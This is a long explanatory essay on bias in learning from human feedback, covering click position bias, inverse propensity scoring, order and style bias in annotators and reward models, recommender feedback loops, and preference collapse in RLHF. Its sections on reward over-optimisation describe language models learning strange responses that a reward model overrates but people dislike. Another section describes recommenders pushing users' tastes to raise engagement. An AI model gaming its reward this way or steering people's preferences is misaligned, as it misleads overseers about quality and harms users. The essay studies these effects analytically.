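The first row alone would be weak evidence, since Google may put a result first mainly when it is much better. But on the swapped page, Google's top-ranked result appeared second, and students still favoured the result on top. The journal version, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007), puts the probability of each row arising by chance at 0.003. That figure is somewhat optimistic, because the test treats clicks as independent when only a few students made all of them.

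Joachims and colleagues suggest that students trusted Google to put the best result first. The survey by Chen and colleagues attributes position bias both to such trust and to people seeing more of the top of a list.

Students did respond to quality, since the average position of the results they clicked moved down from 2.66 on the normal page to 4.03 on the reversed one. But the results they clicked on the reversed page were also worse, with an average rank from the judges of 2.45, compared with 2.10 on the normal page (1 is best). A click therefore suggests that a result looked better than the others the person had seen, which doesn't mean it was good.

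Joachims and colleagues therefore turned clicks into comparisons. If a student clicked the third result but not the second, they counted the third as preferred to the second. In the first group, these comparisons agreed with a judge's preference 80.8 percent of the time, while judges agreed with one another 89.5 percent of the time. Agreement was similar on the swapped and reversed pages, at 79.6 and 83.0 percent. The student had probably looked at the less-preferred result and passed over it, unlike in Bayesian Personalised Ranking.

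A different rule, which counts a clicked result as better than the unclicked one just below it, was even more accurate on the normal page, at 84.1 percent, but fell to 70.0 percent on the reversed page. The rule always rates the higher result as better, so Google's ranking raises its accuracy on a normal page. Even if someone clicked the first result every time, the rule would score 62.4 percent.

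### Dividing by the chance of looking

The simplest correction for position bias assumes that people click a result if they look at it and find it relevant. This is the examination model:

$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{looking at position } k) \times P(\text{relevant})$$

Suppose item A has a relevance of 0.2 and is in first place, where people look 90 percent of the time. Item B has a relevance of 0.3 and is in second place, where they look 45 percent of the time. A's click rate is $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$ and B's is $0.45 \times 0.3 = 0.135$, so the less relevant item is clicked more often. Inverse propensity scoring corrects for this by dividing each click rate by the chance of looking (the propensity), which recovers 0.2 and 0.3.

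The copy rate was also a product of two factors, but copying data couldn't separate them, because both could depend on the answer. Here one factor depends only on the place and the other only on the item, so a developer can separate them by moving items around. If the search engine swaps A and B at random for a small share of searches, it gets four click rates:

| | In first place | In second place | Second divided by first |
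|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| Item B | 0.27 | 0.135 | 0.5 |

Both items lose half their clicks when they move from first place to second, so people look at second place half as often as first. The swaps show this ratio but not how often people look at either place, since people who looked at them 100 and 50 percent of the time could produce the same clicks. The ratio is still enough to rank the items correctly. Search companies can also use swaps that already occur when they test two ranking rules at once and the same page appears in different places.

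Swapping results between positions measures the whole effect of position on clicks, including both where users look and how much they trust the ranking. In Joachims and colleagues' study, students looked at the top two results about equally, so eye-tracking alone would have missed most of the bias. Correcting clicks for position is exact only if moving to a given position multiplies every item's click rate by the same factor. Trust may not have this uniform effect, because it could help poor results more than good ones.

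### Little gain on Baidu's logs

Much of the early evidence for these corrections came from simulated clicks, which researchers often generated with the same model the corrections assume. In 2022 a team released logs of more than 1.2 billion searches on the Chinese search engine Baidu, along with almost 400,000 search results that experts had graded for relevance. In the team's tests, four standard corrections did no better overall than training on raw clicks.

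Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, found reasons to doubt those tests. More than 20 percent of the documents were placeholders with no real content. The original team had used ready-made figures for position bias instead of estimating them from Baidu's logs, and a random order scored higher than any of their models. Hager and colleagues cleaned part of the data, estimated position bias from the logs and retrained the models on about 1.8 million searches.

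Their main measure adds up the experts' grades for the top ten results, with more weight on those near the top. The table shows the scores with their best text features.

| What the training loss looks at | Raw clicks | Best correction |
|---|---|---|
| Each result separately | 7.55 | 7.66 |
| The whole list | 7.84 | 7.89 |
| Pairs, with emphasis on the top of the list | 8.23 | 8.22 |

The choice of loss mattered far more than any correction. In the first row, inverse propensity scoring reduced the score to 7.44. A random order scored 6.69, and BM25, a word-matching formula from the 1990s that doesn't use clicks, scored 9.54, higher than every model. When Hager and colleagues trained language models from scratch with the whole-list loss, inverse propensity scoring reduced the score from 8.48 to 7.45.

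Position bias was clearly present in the logs, and four ways of measuring it produced similar estimates. Models that corrected for it predicted clicks better but did not rank results better according to the experts' grades.

Hager and colleagues offer several possible explanations. Experts and users may not want the same things. The models learned from the top ten results but had to rank candidates drawn from the top 1,000, and only 13 percent of the test queries appeared in the training data. Users may behave in more complicated ways than the examination model allows. Baidu's ranking already put good results first, which makes it hard to separate the effect of quality from that of position.

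De Haan and Hager (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of the Baidu-ULTR Logging Policy on Two-Tower Models*, tested the last explanation and found no evidence for it. A standard correction raised the ranking score from 0.366 to 0.375, where 1 is perfect, and two methods meant to separate quality from position did worse than it did. A model trained on a much smaller set of expert grades reached 0.539. That model had an advantage because experts also graded the test, but the gap is large enough to suggest that clicks and grades measure rather different things.

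*Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) shows with proofs and simulations that an existing ranking can still distort what a model learns from clicks. The ranking causes no distortion if the click model is correct and either the same pages or similar ones appear in different positions. If the model is wrong and its errors vary with position, the ranking amplifies those errors. Inverse propensity scoring, which uses the probability that a page would appear in its position, reduced the distortion, but only when the existing ranking included some randomness.

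Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025) had more success in *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* by questioning what an unclicked result means. Of the Baidu searches with any clicks, about two-thirds had one click and a third had two. They argue that people often stop once they have what they need and leave other good results unclicked, so they gave less weight to searches where this seemed likely.

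| Method | Ranking score (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| Treating unclicked results near the top as bad | 0.4085 |
| Word matching | 0.4769 |
| Inverse propensity scoring by position | 0.4925 |
| Raw clicks | 0.4948 |
| Correction by position and by search | 0.5020 |

When a page is full of good results, people often leave some unclicked without rejecting them. The worst method treated any result that people probably saw but didn't click as probably rejected. Treating every uncopied chatbot answer as a failure would be the same mistake.

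*RewardRank* (2025) also looks beyond single results by training on whether a list received any clicks. It scores 8.42 on Hager and colleagues' main measure, against 8.23 for their best reranking model. These later gains are small, and the score is still well below the 9.54 from word matching.

### Two answers side by side

Comparing two answers for RLHF is simpler than ranking search results because there are only two positions, the annotator is supposed to read both answers, and the developer can put either one on the left. Some annotators will still favour one side out of habit or because they are rushing.

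Suppose one judgement in five simply picks the left answer and the rest are honest. The table shows how often answer A would win.

| People who really prefer A | A always on the left | A always on the right | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 56% | 36% | 46% |
| 70% | 76% | 56% | 66% |
| 95% | 96% | 76% | 86% |

If A is always on the left, it wins a comparison that it should lose 45 to 55. This could easily happen if a developer always showed the new model's answer first. A random order gives both answers the same help, so the better one still wins on average. If a share $g$ of judgements simply picks the left and a share $p$ of people really prefer A, then with random order A wins

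$$(1-g)\,p + \tfrac{g}{2}$$

of the time. With $p = 0.7$ and $g = 0.2$, that is $0.56 + 0.10 = 0.66$.

With the smaller margin, the developer needs about two-thirds more comparisons to be equally sure that A is better. The gap between the fitted Bradley–Terry scores also shrinks, from 0.85 to 0.66 for the 70 percent preference and from 2.94 to 1.82 for the 95 percent one. Large gaps shrink proportionally more, so the reward model underestimates how much worse the bad answers are, and training penalizes the language model less for producing them.

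Random order also lets the developer measure the bias, provided they record which answer was on the left. Without a bias, the left answer would win half the time. Here it wins 60 percent of the time, which implies that $g$ is 0.2, and the developer can work back from 66 percent to 70. This method detects only a net preference for one side. If a tenth of judgements always went to the left answer and a tenth always went to the right, the margins would shrink just as much, but the left answer would still win exactly half the time.

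Another possibility is that people use order mainly to break ties. A developer can model this by adding a term $\beta$ for the left side, similar to the one for length:

$$P(\text{left wins}) = \sigma(r_{\text{left}} - r_{\text{right}} + \beta)$$

With $\beta = 0.41$, the left answer wins 60 percent of evenly matched pairs, as before. But with random order, a 70 percent preference is now measured as 69 percent, and a 95 percent preference hardly changes. The developer can find out which description fits by checking the pairs with a clear favourite. If people sometimes pick the left answer regardless of its content, it should win 60 percent of those pairs too. If they use position only to break ties, the left answer should win about 52 percent when the preference is 95 to 5.

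The same approach works for AI judges. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) describes language models' tendency to choose by position in a list as well studied. An AI judge can compare each pair of answers in both orders without remembering its first verdict, which a person would find difficult. If the verdict changes with the order, the developer can count half a win for each answer. Throwing such pairs away would exaggerate the remaining preferences, as dropping ties does.

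### Order effects in reward models

A standard reward model scores each answer separately, so whether an answer appears on the left or right can't affect its score. However, the order of options within a prompt can. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on multiple-choice questions. They moved the correct option between positions A and D and measured how often each model scored the correct answer highest.

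| Reward model | Spread on school maths | Spread on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (the oldest) | 27.7 | 15.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 17.2 | 1.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 10.8 | 5.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 7.8 | 2.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.6 | 0.8 |

The spread is the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions, in percentage points. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the other four models favoured the first over the last. The effect also appeared when the prompt listed the options in an ordinary sentence. On maths questions in that form, Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a major reward-model benchmark at the time, had a 24.3-point gap in accuracy between the first and last positions.

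Reward models seldom score multiple-choice questions in practice, but users often list options. If someone asks whether to take the train, the bus or a plane, a chatbot trained on such a reward model might learn to recommend the train too often. Randomising the order of the answers during annotation wouldn't prevent this, because the options are in the user's question.

Fein and colleagues removed the directions in each model's internal activations that encode position. This cut DeBERTa's spread on maths from 27.7 to 4.3 points but made no difference for Skywork-Llama-8B. A developer could instead shuffle the options, score the same answer under each order and average the scores, though this takes more computation.

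### Formatting and style

Formatting is harder to control for than order because it is part of the answer. If one model writes bullet points and another writes paragraphs, swapping the answers' positions doesn't remove that difference.

Presentation can strongly affect a reward model's scores even when the substance is the same. Fein and colleagues found that opening a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" made the models an average of 22.6 percentage points less likely to score it above a wrong one. They also had a language model rewrite correct maths solutions at greater length. DeBERTa then scored the correct solution above a wrong one 83.7 percent of the time, up from 49.5. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the figure fell from 81.2 to 56.2 percent, perhaps because its developers had tried to remove a preference for length and overcorrected.

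Some of the effect may come from styles that are hard to name. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each of 4,800 responses was of a particular language model's writing, compared with nine others, and correlated this with reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. A reward model may therefore favour one language model's phrasing, though the correlations could also arise because that language model writes better answers.

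A developer can measure the effect of formatting by assigning it at random. Half the annotators might see an answer with bullet points and half the same words in paragraphs, with the same rival answer in both cases. Any difference in how often the answer wins comes from the formatting. This effect may or may not be a bias, since bullet points may help someone follow a recipe but add nothing to advice about a divorce. Testing how well people can use each version would help to determine which it is.

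### What randomisation makes unnecessary

When annotators compare two answers in random order, developers can find out which is better without estimating how often people look at each side. Some annotators may read only the left answer and pick it because it seems good enough, but this favors neither answer, since each is on the left half the time. Similarly, if an image generator makes four pictures from the same prompt and doesn't sort them, a preference for the top-left picture adds noise but no consistent error.

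Randomizing the order of answers doesn't correct for the parts of an answer that people skip. If annotators stop reading halfway through long answers, a mistake near the end has little effect on their choice wherever the answer appears, and a strong opening has too much. The examination model is still useful here. A developer could record how far people scroll, or plant the same mistake near the beginning of some answers and near the end of others and compare how often annotators catch it.

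Products that sort several drafts by predicted quality have the same problem as search engines, because a draft's position affects whether users choose it. They need to either swap drafts at random occasionally or estimate the effect of position. Regenerated answers are even harder to compare, because one answer always comes first and only some users ask for the second. A developer can prepare two answers in advance and choose at random which to show first. That separates the effect of quality from the effect of order, but the comparison still leaves out everyone who was satisfied with the first answer or gave up after reading it.

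## What happens when a system learns from choices it has shaped?

Users react to what a recommender shows them, developers retrain it on those reactions, and the retrained system determines what users can react to next. Chen and colleagues describe this as a loop between users, data and the model.

Suppose a music service has two new songs. Half of all listeners would like song A and 60 percent would like song B. The service plays each song to ten people. Five like A but only four like B, which would get four or fewer likes about one time in six. From then on, the service plays whichever song has the higher share of likes. Unless A does badly early on, its share settles near 50 percent, while B's stays at 40 percent because the service no longer plays it. A million more plays would improve the service's estimate for A but add no information about B.

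If the service had overrated B instead, it would have played B often, and listeners' reactions would have brought the estimate down. A recommender's feedback loop therefore tends to correct overestimates and preserve underestimates.

### Simulating the loop

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates 100 users whose tastes never change. Ten new items arrive at each step, and every user picks one item they haven't had before. Users have a good idea of what they will like, but they favour items near the top of their list. It compares four standard recommenders with one that recommends at random and an ideal one given everyone's tastes.

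They measured how far each user's choices overlapped with those of the most similar other user. People with similar tastes should often choose the same things, so the baseline was the overlap under the ideal recommender. When they trained the recommenders once, overlap rose slightly above this baseline and then fell back. When they retrained at every step, overlap kept rising for all four standard recommenders, and users got no more value from their choices. The users who lost the most value compared with the ideal generally had the most excess overlap.

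The two conditions also differed in their starting data. The recommenders trained once started with 50 steps of choices that no recommendation had influenced, while the retrained ones started with only ten. Some of the extra overlap may come from starting with less of this data.

In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) built a more realistic simulation from the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening records of 366 Last.fm users. They retrained eight recommenders every month for two simulated years and varied how often users followed the recommendations. On the Amazon data, sales usually became concentrated on fewer products when users followed recommendations more often. With one recommender, the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all products sell equally and close to 1 when a few account for almost all sales, rose from 0.71 to 0.95. On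 the Last.fm data, the coefficient changed little.

Each simulated user's consumption also became less varied over the two years, which Barlacchi and colleagues attribute to the loop. But this happened at every tested rate of following recommendations, including zero. Of the items users considered on their own, 40 percent came from their past favourites, so their choices may have narrowed even without a recommender.

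### What happens on real platforms

Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to favour items that are already popular or, in some definitions, to favour them more than their popularity warrants. Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2023) reviewed 123 papers in *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* and found that tests with real users were very rare. They also criticise the common assumption that recommending popular items is harmful in itself. Some items are popular because they are good, and popular items may suit a new user the system knows nothing about.

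Existing field tests have had mixed results. Klimashevskaia and colleagues describe one at a North American retailer, where a recommender increased sales of niche products but increased sales of popular ones more, so total sales became less diverse. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a randomised test at an online music store in which collaborative filtering, which recommends from other customers' behaviour, reduced the diversity of total sales. Random recommendations increased diversity, and most of the other methods had no effect on it.

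Spotify's results were the opposite of the retailer's. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analysed an experiment on 852,937 users who had never played a podcast on Spotify. Half saw podcasts chosen from their music listening, and half saw the most popular podcasts among people of their age, gender and country. Personalisation increased podcast streams by 28.9 percent and the diversity of listening across users by 6 percent. Among people who played at least one podcast, individual listening was 11.5 percent less diverse with personalisation, but personalisation also changed who was in that group, so the comparison doesn't cleanly measure its effect.

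The choice of comparison explains part of the disagreement. Personalised suggestions can easily spread listening more widely than a list of hits does, but that doesn't mean they spread it more widely than people would by themselves.

Recent improvements to Netflix's recommender have made recommendations and viewing less concentrated on the most popular titles. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) covers 8.56 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the original recommender, while the other got each improvement as Netflix released it. The improvements cut the concentration of recommendations by 5.7 percent and of plays by 1.2 percent, measured by the sum of titles' squared shares. Viewing hours rose by 0.37 percent. Moderately popular titles gained at the expense of the biggest hits, while the least popular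 half of the catalogue barely changed. Aridor and colleagues, all Netflix employees at the time, suggest that a weak recommender falls back on hits when it has too little data about other titles, and that a better one needs less data to find the right audience, though the least popular titles still generate too little for it to do so.

An earlier Netflix study fits this explanation. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates that going back to matrix factorisation would cut engagement by 4 percent, and ranking by popularity would cut it by 12 percent. Either change would also make viewing less diverse.

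These experiments show that popularity bias depends on the algorithm and can shrink as the algorithm improves. They don't measure the feedback loop, because Spotify's recommendations stayed fixed during the experiment and Netflix compared two recommenders for only two months. A direct test would have to keep two groups' data apart and retrain a separate system on each group's data for much longer.

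### When the system changes what people want

In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, the feedback loop distorts the data but doesn't change anyone's tastes, so a listener who never hears song B would still enjoy it. A system may also change people's tastes, so that a listener who would once have enjoyed B no longer would. The two cases can look identical in a log of plays, but playing B to people at random can correct only the distorted data.

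Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, model a user whose interest in an item, $\mu$, changes each time the system shows it. The user clicks with probability $\sigma(\mu)$, the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. A click raises the interest by a small amount $\delta$, and ignoring the item lowers it by the same amount. The average change per showing is therefore

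$$\delta\,\big(2\sigma(\mu) - 1\big)$$

A user with an interest of 0.2 clicks 55 percent of the time, and the average change in interest is $0.1\,\delta$. At an interest of 2, the user clicks 88 percent of the time, and the average change is $0.76\,\delta$. Interest therefore grows faster the more interested the user already is. Jiang and colleagues prove that under fairly mild conditions of this kind, interest in an item that the system keeps showing grows or falls without limit.

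They then simulated five recommenders, each choosing five of 100 items at every step. A recommender that knew the user's current interests exactly drove those interests to extremes faster than two that had to learn from clicks, and one that chose at random was slowest. Greater accuracy sped up the drift because the system kept showing what the user already liked. Adding a large supply of new items slowed the drift, and in some cases stopped it, because no single item came up often enough to push the user's interest in it to an extreme.

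These results depend on the assumption that clicking increases interest. People also get bored, and the paper's appendix shows that interests can settle if they tend to return to a stable level. The simulation seems to include some boredom by accident. Jiang and colleagues drew $\delta$ from a range centred on zero, so for about half the items, a click reduces interest. By the formula above, interest in those items would hover around indifference, although Jiang and colleagues state that interest in every item runs to an extreme.

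Training a recommender to maximise long-term engagement may also lead it to change people's tastes, because some tastes are easier to satisfy. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) reports simulations in which a system trained this way pushed users' preferences towards a single point. A system that maximised only immediate engagement did the same to a lesser degree. Carroll and colleagues propose penalising a recommender for moving tastes away from where they would "naturally" have gone, which they approximate by simulating a random feed. On their measure, the long-term system did 35 percent worse than the short-term one, which did 40 percent worse than a system trained with the penalty. However, a random feed also influences people, so it is an imperfect baseline. The penalty would also discourage some changes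 that may be welcome, such as learning to enjoy opera.

Some of the best evidence from real users concerns political opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users of X to use either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, but had no detectable effect on party identification or hostility towards the other party. Switching the other way made no significant difference.

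One likely reason is that people who switched to the algorithm began following conservative activists, whose posts would keep appearing in a chronological feed. But only 24 percent had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment, and they may respond differently from those who stayed with the default. The experiment shows that a feed can change opinions and suggests that the change may persist after people stop using it, but it doesn't show that the algorithm had learned to change opinions.

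### Exploring on purpose

The usual way to break the loop is exploration, which means showing people some items mainly to learn about them. One common method ranks each item by its average result plus a bonus for uncertainty, such as

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of times the system has shown the item and $t$ is the total for all items. After 1,000 plays in total, song B's ten plays would earn it a bonus of 1.18, while song A's 990 would earn 0.12. B would get another chance, and its bonus would shrink as listeners reacted.

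Exploration can hurt a recommender's results at first and improve them later. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested a recommender that reserved some slots for new and little-watched videos on a short-video service with billions of users. An ordinary experiment would have missed most of the benefit, because any video that exploration made popular would also have reached users in the comparison group. Su and colleagues therefore divided the videos between the two groups as well as the users. After a set number of positive reactions, a video lost its reserved slots and competed normally. Over three months, exploration led about 50 percent more videos to collect over 10,000 further positive reactions, and the increase was similar for those that collected over 10 million. Su and colleagues warn that showing videos whose appeal is less certain often reduces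 engagement in the short term.

Exploration doesn't necessarily give items equal exposure. In *Mitigating Exposure Bias in Online Learning to Rank Recommendation*, Mansoury, Mobasher and van Hoof (2024) found that algorithms with an uncertainty bonus still concentrated exposure on a few items in the long run. The researchers spread exposure more evenly, without losing accuracy, by giving more credit for clicks further down the list. Equal exposure is meant to be fair to creators, but a system doesn't need it to estimate tastes correctly. It only needs to play a song often enough to establish that listeners dislike it.

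A developer can also record how likely the system was to show each item, then use inverse propensity scoring to correct for uneven exposure. Chaney and colleagues advise developers at least to log which recommendations were in place when a person chose. In a preliminary trial, they found that weighting could make their simulated users' choices less alike and more valuable to them. But weighting can't correct for items that had no chance of being shown, so developers often also show random items in a small share of traffic.

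Learning from random recommendations takes many plays when the catalogue is large. If a service with 1,000 songs picks the song at random for 1 percent of plays, a million plays produce about ten random plays of each song. Estimating the share of listeners who like a song to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 100 random plays of it, so the service would need ten million plays in total. A model that pools evidence from similar songs would need fewer.

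The Chinese video app Kuaishou ran such a programme for two weeks in 2022, and Gao, Li and colleagues (2022) published the data in *KuaiRand*. With a fixed probability, the app replaced a recommended video with one drawn at random from a pool of 7,583, without telling users. The data set contains 1,186,059 of these replacements. Gao and colleagues withheld the probability as a commercial secret. They kept only the 27,285 of more than 200,000 users who had seen at least ten random videos, which left mostly heavy users even though the videos were chosen at random.

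### How RLHF moves away from its data

In RLHF, training moves the language model's responses away from the ones people judged, and so away from where the reward model is reliable. This is a coverage problem like song B's, but with the opposite effect. The mistakes that matter most during training are overestimates, and while the reward model stays fixed, no human feedback on the new responses corrects them.

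Suppose one response in 1,000 has a strange feature that makes the reward model score it above every ordinary response, although people would dislike it. A developer who generates ten responses and keeps the one with the highest score will pick a strange one 1 percent of the time. With 1,000 responses, that rises to 63 percent. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, so that such responses become common.

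Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect, called reward over-optimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by the large one, then optimised language models against the smaller models. The scores given by the smaller models kept rising, while those given by the large model rose at first and then fell.

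They described how far a language model had moved by $d$, the square root of its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. For the method of generating many responses and keeping the best, the true gain followed

$$d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at $d = a/2b$, and at twice that distance it has vanished. For reinforcement learning, the formula was $d\,(a - b \ln d)$. Larger reward models and more comparisons allowed more optimisation before the decline. The penalty for moving away from the starting model worked much like stopping early and didn't produce a better result at a given distance, though Gao, Schulman and Hilton cautioned that this might depend on their settings.

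Researchers later found the problem in other forms of training. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) saw similar declines in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) tried averaging several reward models, expecting each to overrate different things. This helped but didn't eliminate the problem, because the models shared some of their errors. Developers face the same limit when they collect more labels from annotators who are all misled by length.

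### From a 60–40 preference to 98 percent

Optimisation can also narrow a language model's output when the reward model is exactly right. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer one style of answer and 40 percent prefer another. The gap between their Bradley–Terry scores is $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. With a drift penalty of weight $\beta$, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective is

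$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

If the starting model uses both styles equally often, the trained model uses them in the ratio $1.5^{1/\beta}$ to 1.

| Drift penalty $\beta$ | Answers in the more popular style | Pairs of answers that contain both styles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 43% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 3% |

With a penalty of 1, the trained model uses each style as often as people prefer it, but lowering the penalty to 0.1 almost eliminates the style that 40 percent of people prefer. The match at 1 also depends on the starting model using both styles equally often. If the starting model had used the popular style 80 percent of the time, the model trained with a penalty of 1 would use it 86 percent of the time.

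Xiao and colleagues (2024) call this preference collapse. They propose replacing the drift penalty with a term that rewards variety, chosen so that the model's answers reproduce the 60–40 split regardless of the starting model.

But reproducing the split isn't obviously better. If the model doesn't know which style a user prefers, using the popular one 98 percent of the time gives about 60 percent of users the style they want. A 60–40 mixture does so for only 52 percent ($0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4$). The narrowing most harms users who prefer the less popular style, because they rarely get it, and anyone who asks for several ideas and gets the same one repeatedly. A model that learned each user's taste could do better than either policy.

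Annotators' liking for familiar text may narrow output further. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, found that when two responses were equally correct, people tended to prefer the one that a language model considered more probable. They call this typicality bias and represent it by adding $\alpha \ln \pi_0(y)$ to the reward. The policy then becomes

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

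Suppose two jokes are equally good, but the starting model tells the first one 60 percent of the time. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 6 and the trained model tells that joke 92 percent of the time. Some of the preference for familiar wording may be legitimate, since such wording is often easier to follow. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse when they asked for several answers with their probabilities instead of one answer. That suggests training had made the alternatives less likely without removing them.

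### What fresh comparisons repair

The standard remedy for over-optimisation is to collect new comparisons from the current policy, as Meta did repeatedly for Llama 2. If the language model has learned a strange habit that the reward model overrates, annotators see it and can reject it, and the next reward model scores it lower. This gives RLHF back the correction that recommenders get when listeners react to an overrated song.

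It also brings back the recommender's weakness, because annotators can't judge what the policy no longer writes. In the example with a penalty of 0.1, about 340 of every 10,000 pairs would contain both styles, enough to measure the 60–40 preference to within about five percentage points. If the developer then started another round from the narrowed model with the same settings, the less popular style would fall to 0.03 percent of answers, and only about six pairs in 10,000 would contain both. If people came to prefer the less popular style, the developer would hardly notice. Keeping the original model as the reference for the drift penalty would prevent this compounding, although the policy would still use the more popular style in 98 percent of answers.

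RLHF developers can explore more easily than recommenders can, because no user has to receive a worse answer. They can ask for answers in neglected styles, or include answers from older models and other companies' models, and pay annotators to judge them. This takes annotators' time, some of which goes to responses that the developer would never want to release.

Logging is easier too, because a language model can calculate the exact probability of anything it writes. But those probabilities are hard to use as weights. If a new model gives each of an answer's 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) a probability 10 percent higher than the old model did, the answer's weight is $1.1^{100}$, or almost 14,000, so a few answers would dominate any estimate. It is more practical to record the probability of broader choices, such as which model or requested style produced each answer.

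Fresh comparisons also reflect the tastes of people who may have been reading chatbots' writing for years. Some evidence suggests that this writing affects how people express themselves. Yakura and colleagues (2024) found that after ChatGPT's release, speakers in academic talks on YouTube more often used words that are common in its writing, such as "delve". People can use a word more often without preferring answers that contain it, and some speakers may have been reading from scripts that ChatGPT helped to write. But if annotators come to like what models typically produce, new labels will make the existing style look better each year, and collecting more labels won't reveal that the annotators' tastes have changed. A developer could test for this change by randomly assigning some people to use a chatbot heavily for several months and others to avoid it, then asking both groups to judge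 the same unlabelled mixture of human and model writing.

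## What should count when behaviour and stated preference disagree?

Even when people's tastes stay the same, they don't always choose what they say they want. Netflix members rated documentaries higher but watched silly films more often. A developer could rank by viewing, assuming that members rated films to make a good impression, or rank by ratings, assuming that the viewing was a lapse in self-control. The ratings and viewing records don't show which assumption is right, and the answer may vary from one person or evening to the next.

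### A user with two sets of preferences

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach. Their mathematical model describes the same ambiguity when someone scrolls through a feed.

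In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self gets an average value $v$ from each item while interested, and gives up an alternative worth $W$ by spending the time on the platform. After each item it stays interested with probability $q$. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it. The impulsive self responds only to the item on the screen. With probability $p$ the item appeals to it, and the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the content's moreishness.

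A visit therefore has two parts. The reflective self stays interested for an average of $1/(1-q)$ items and gains $v - W$ from each. The user then carries on out of impulse for an average of $p/(1-p)$ items and loses $W$ on each. The expected number of items $T$ and the expected net value $S$ are

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The reflective self decides whether to visit at all, and stays away if $S$ would be negative.

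The platform's only goal in this model is to make its users happy, but it can measure only $T$. Suppose $W = 1$ and $v = 2$.

| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Items per visit | Net value per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Most moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

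Two of these changes lengthen the average visit from five items to eight, so they look the same in the platform's logs. But one raises the visit's value to the user from 5 to 8, and the other cuts it to 2. If the platform keeps making its content more moreish, visits get longer until they are worth nothing to the user, who then quits. This could explain why some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

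Engagement can also mislead even when the user doesn't act impulsively. Suppose someone who wants to fix a tap can watch two short, clear videos ($v = 4$, $q = 0.5$) and gain 6, or ten videos from a drawn-out series ($v = 1.5$, $q = 0.9$) and gain 5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content differs from the most useful, it is either more moreish, or it takes longer to satisfy the user and gives less value per item.

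Some moreishness can be good for the user, because content that grabs people may also be more enjoyable. Suppose $q$ stays at 0.8 and each item's value rises with moreishness, so that $v = 2 + 0.8p$. The user then does best at $p = 0.5$, with six items per visit and a net value of 6. Engagement peaks at about $p = 0.9$, where the user sees 13.6 items per visit and gains nothing. Up to $p = 0.5$, engagement is a good guide to what the user wants. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that engagement is a good guide in general if no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value.

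The model makes the debatable assumption that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones. Someone who planned to watch a documentary but enjoyed a silly film after a hard day may have nothing to regret. Their reflective self may have been too strict, a possibility the model can't represent.

### Asking users which case applies

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms look for harmful moreishness by asking people after a visit how satisfied they are, then comparing the answers with the length of the visit. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too moreish.

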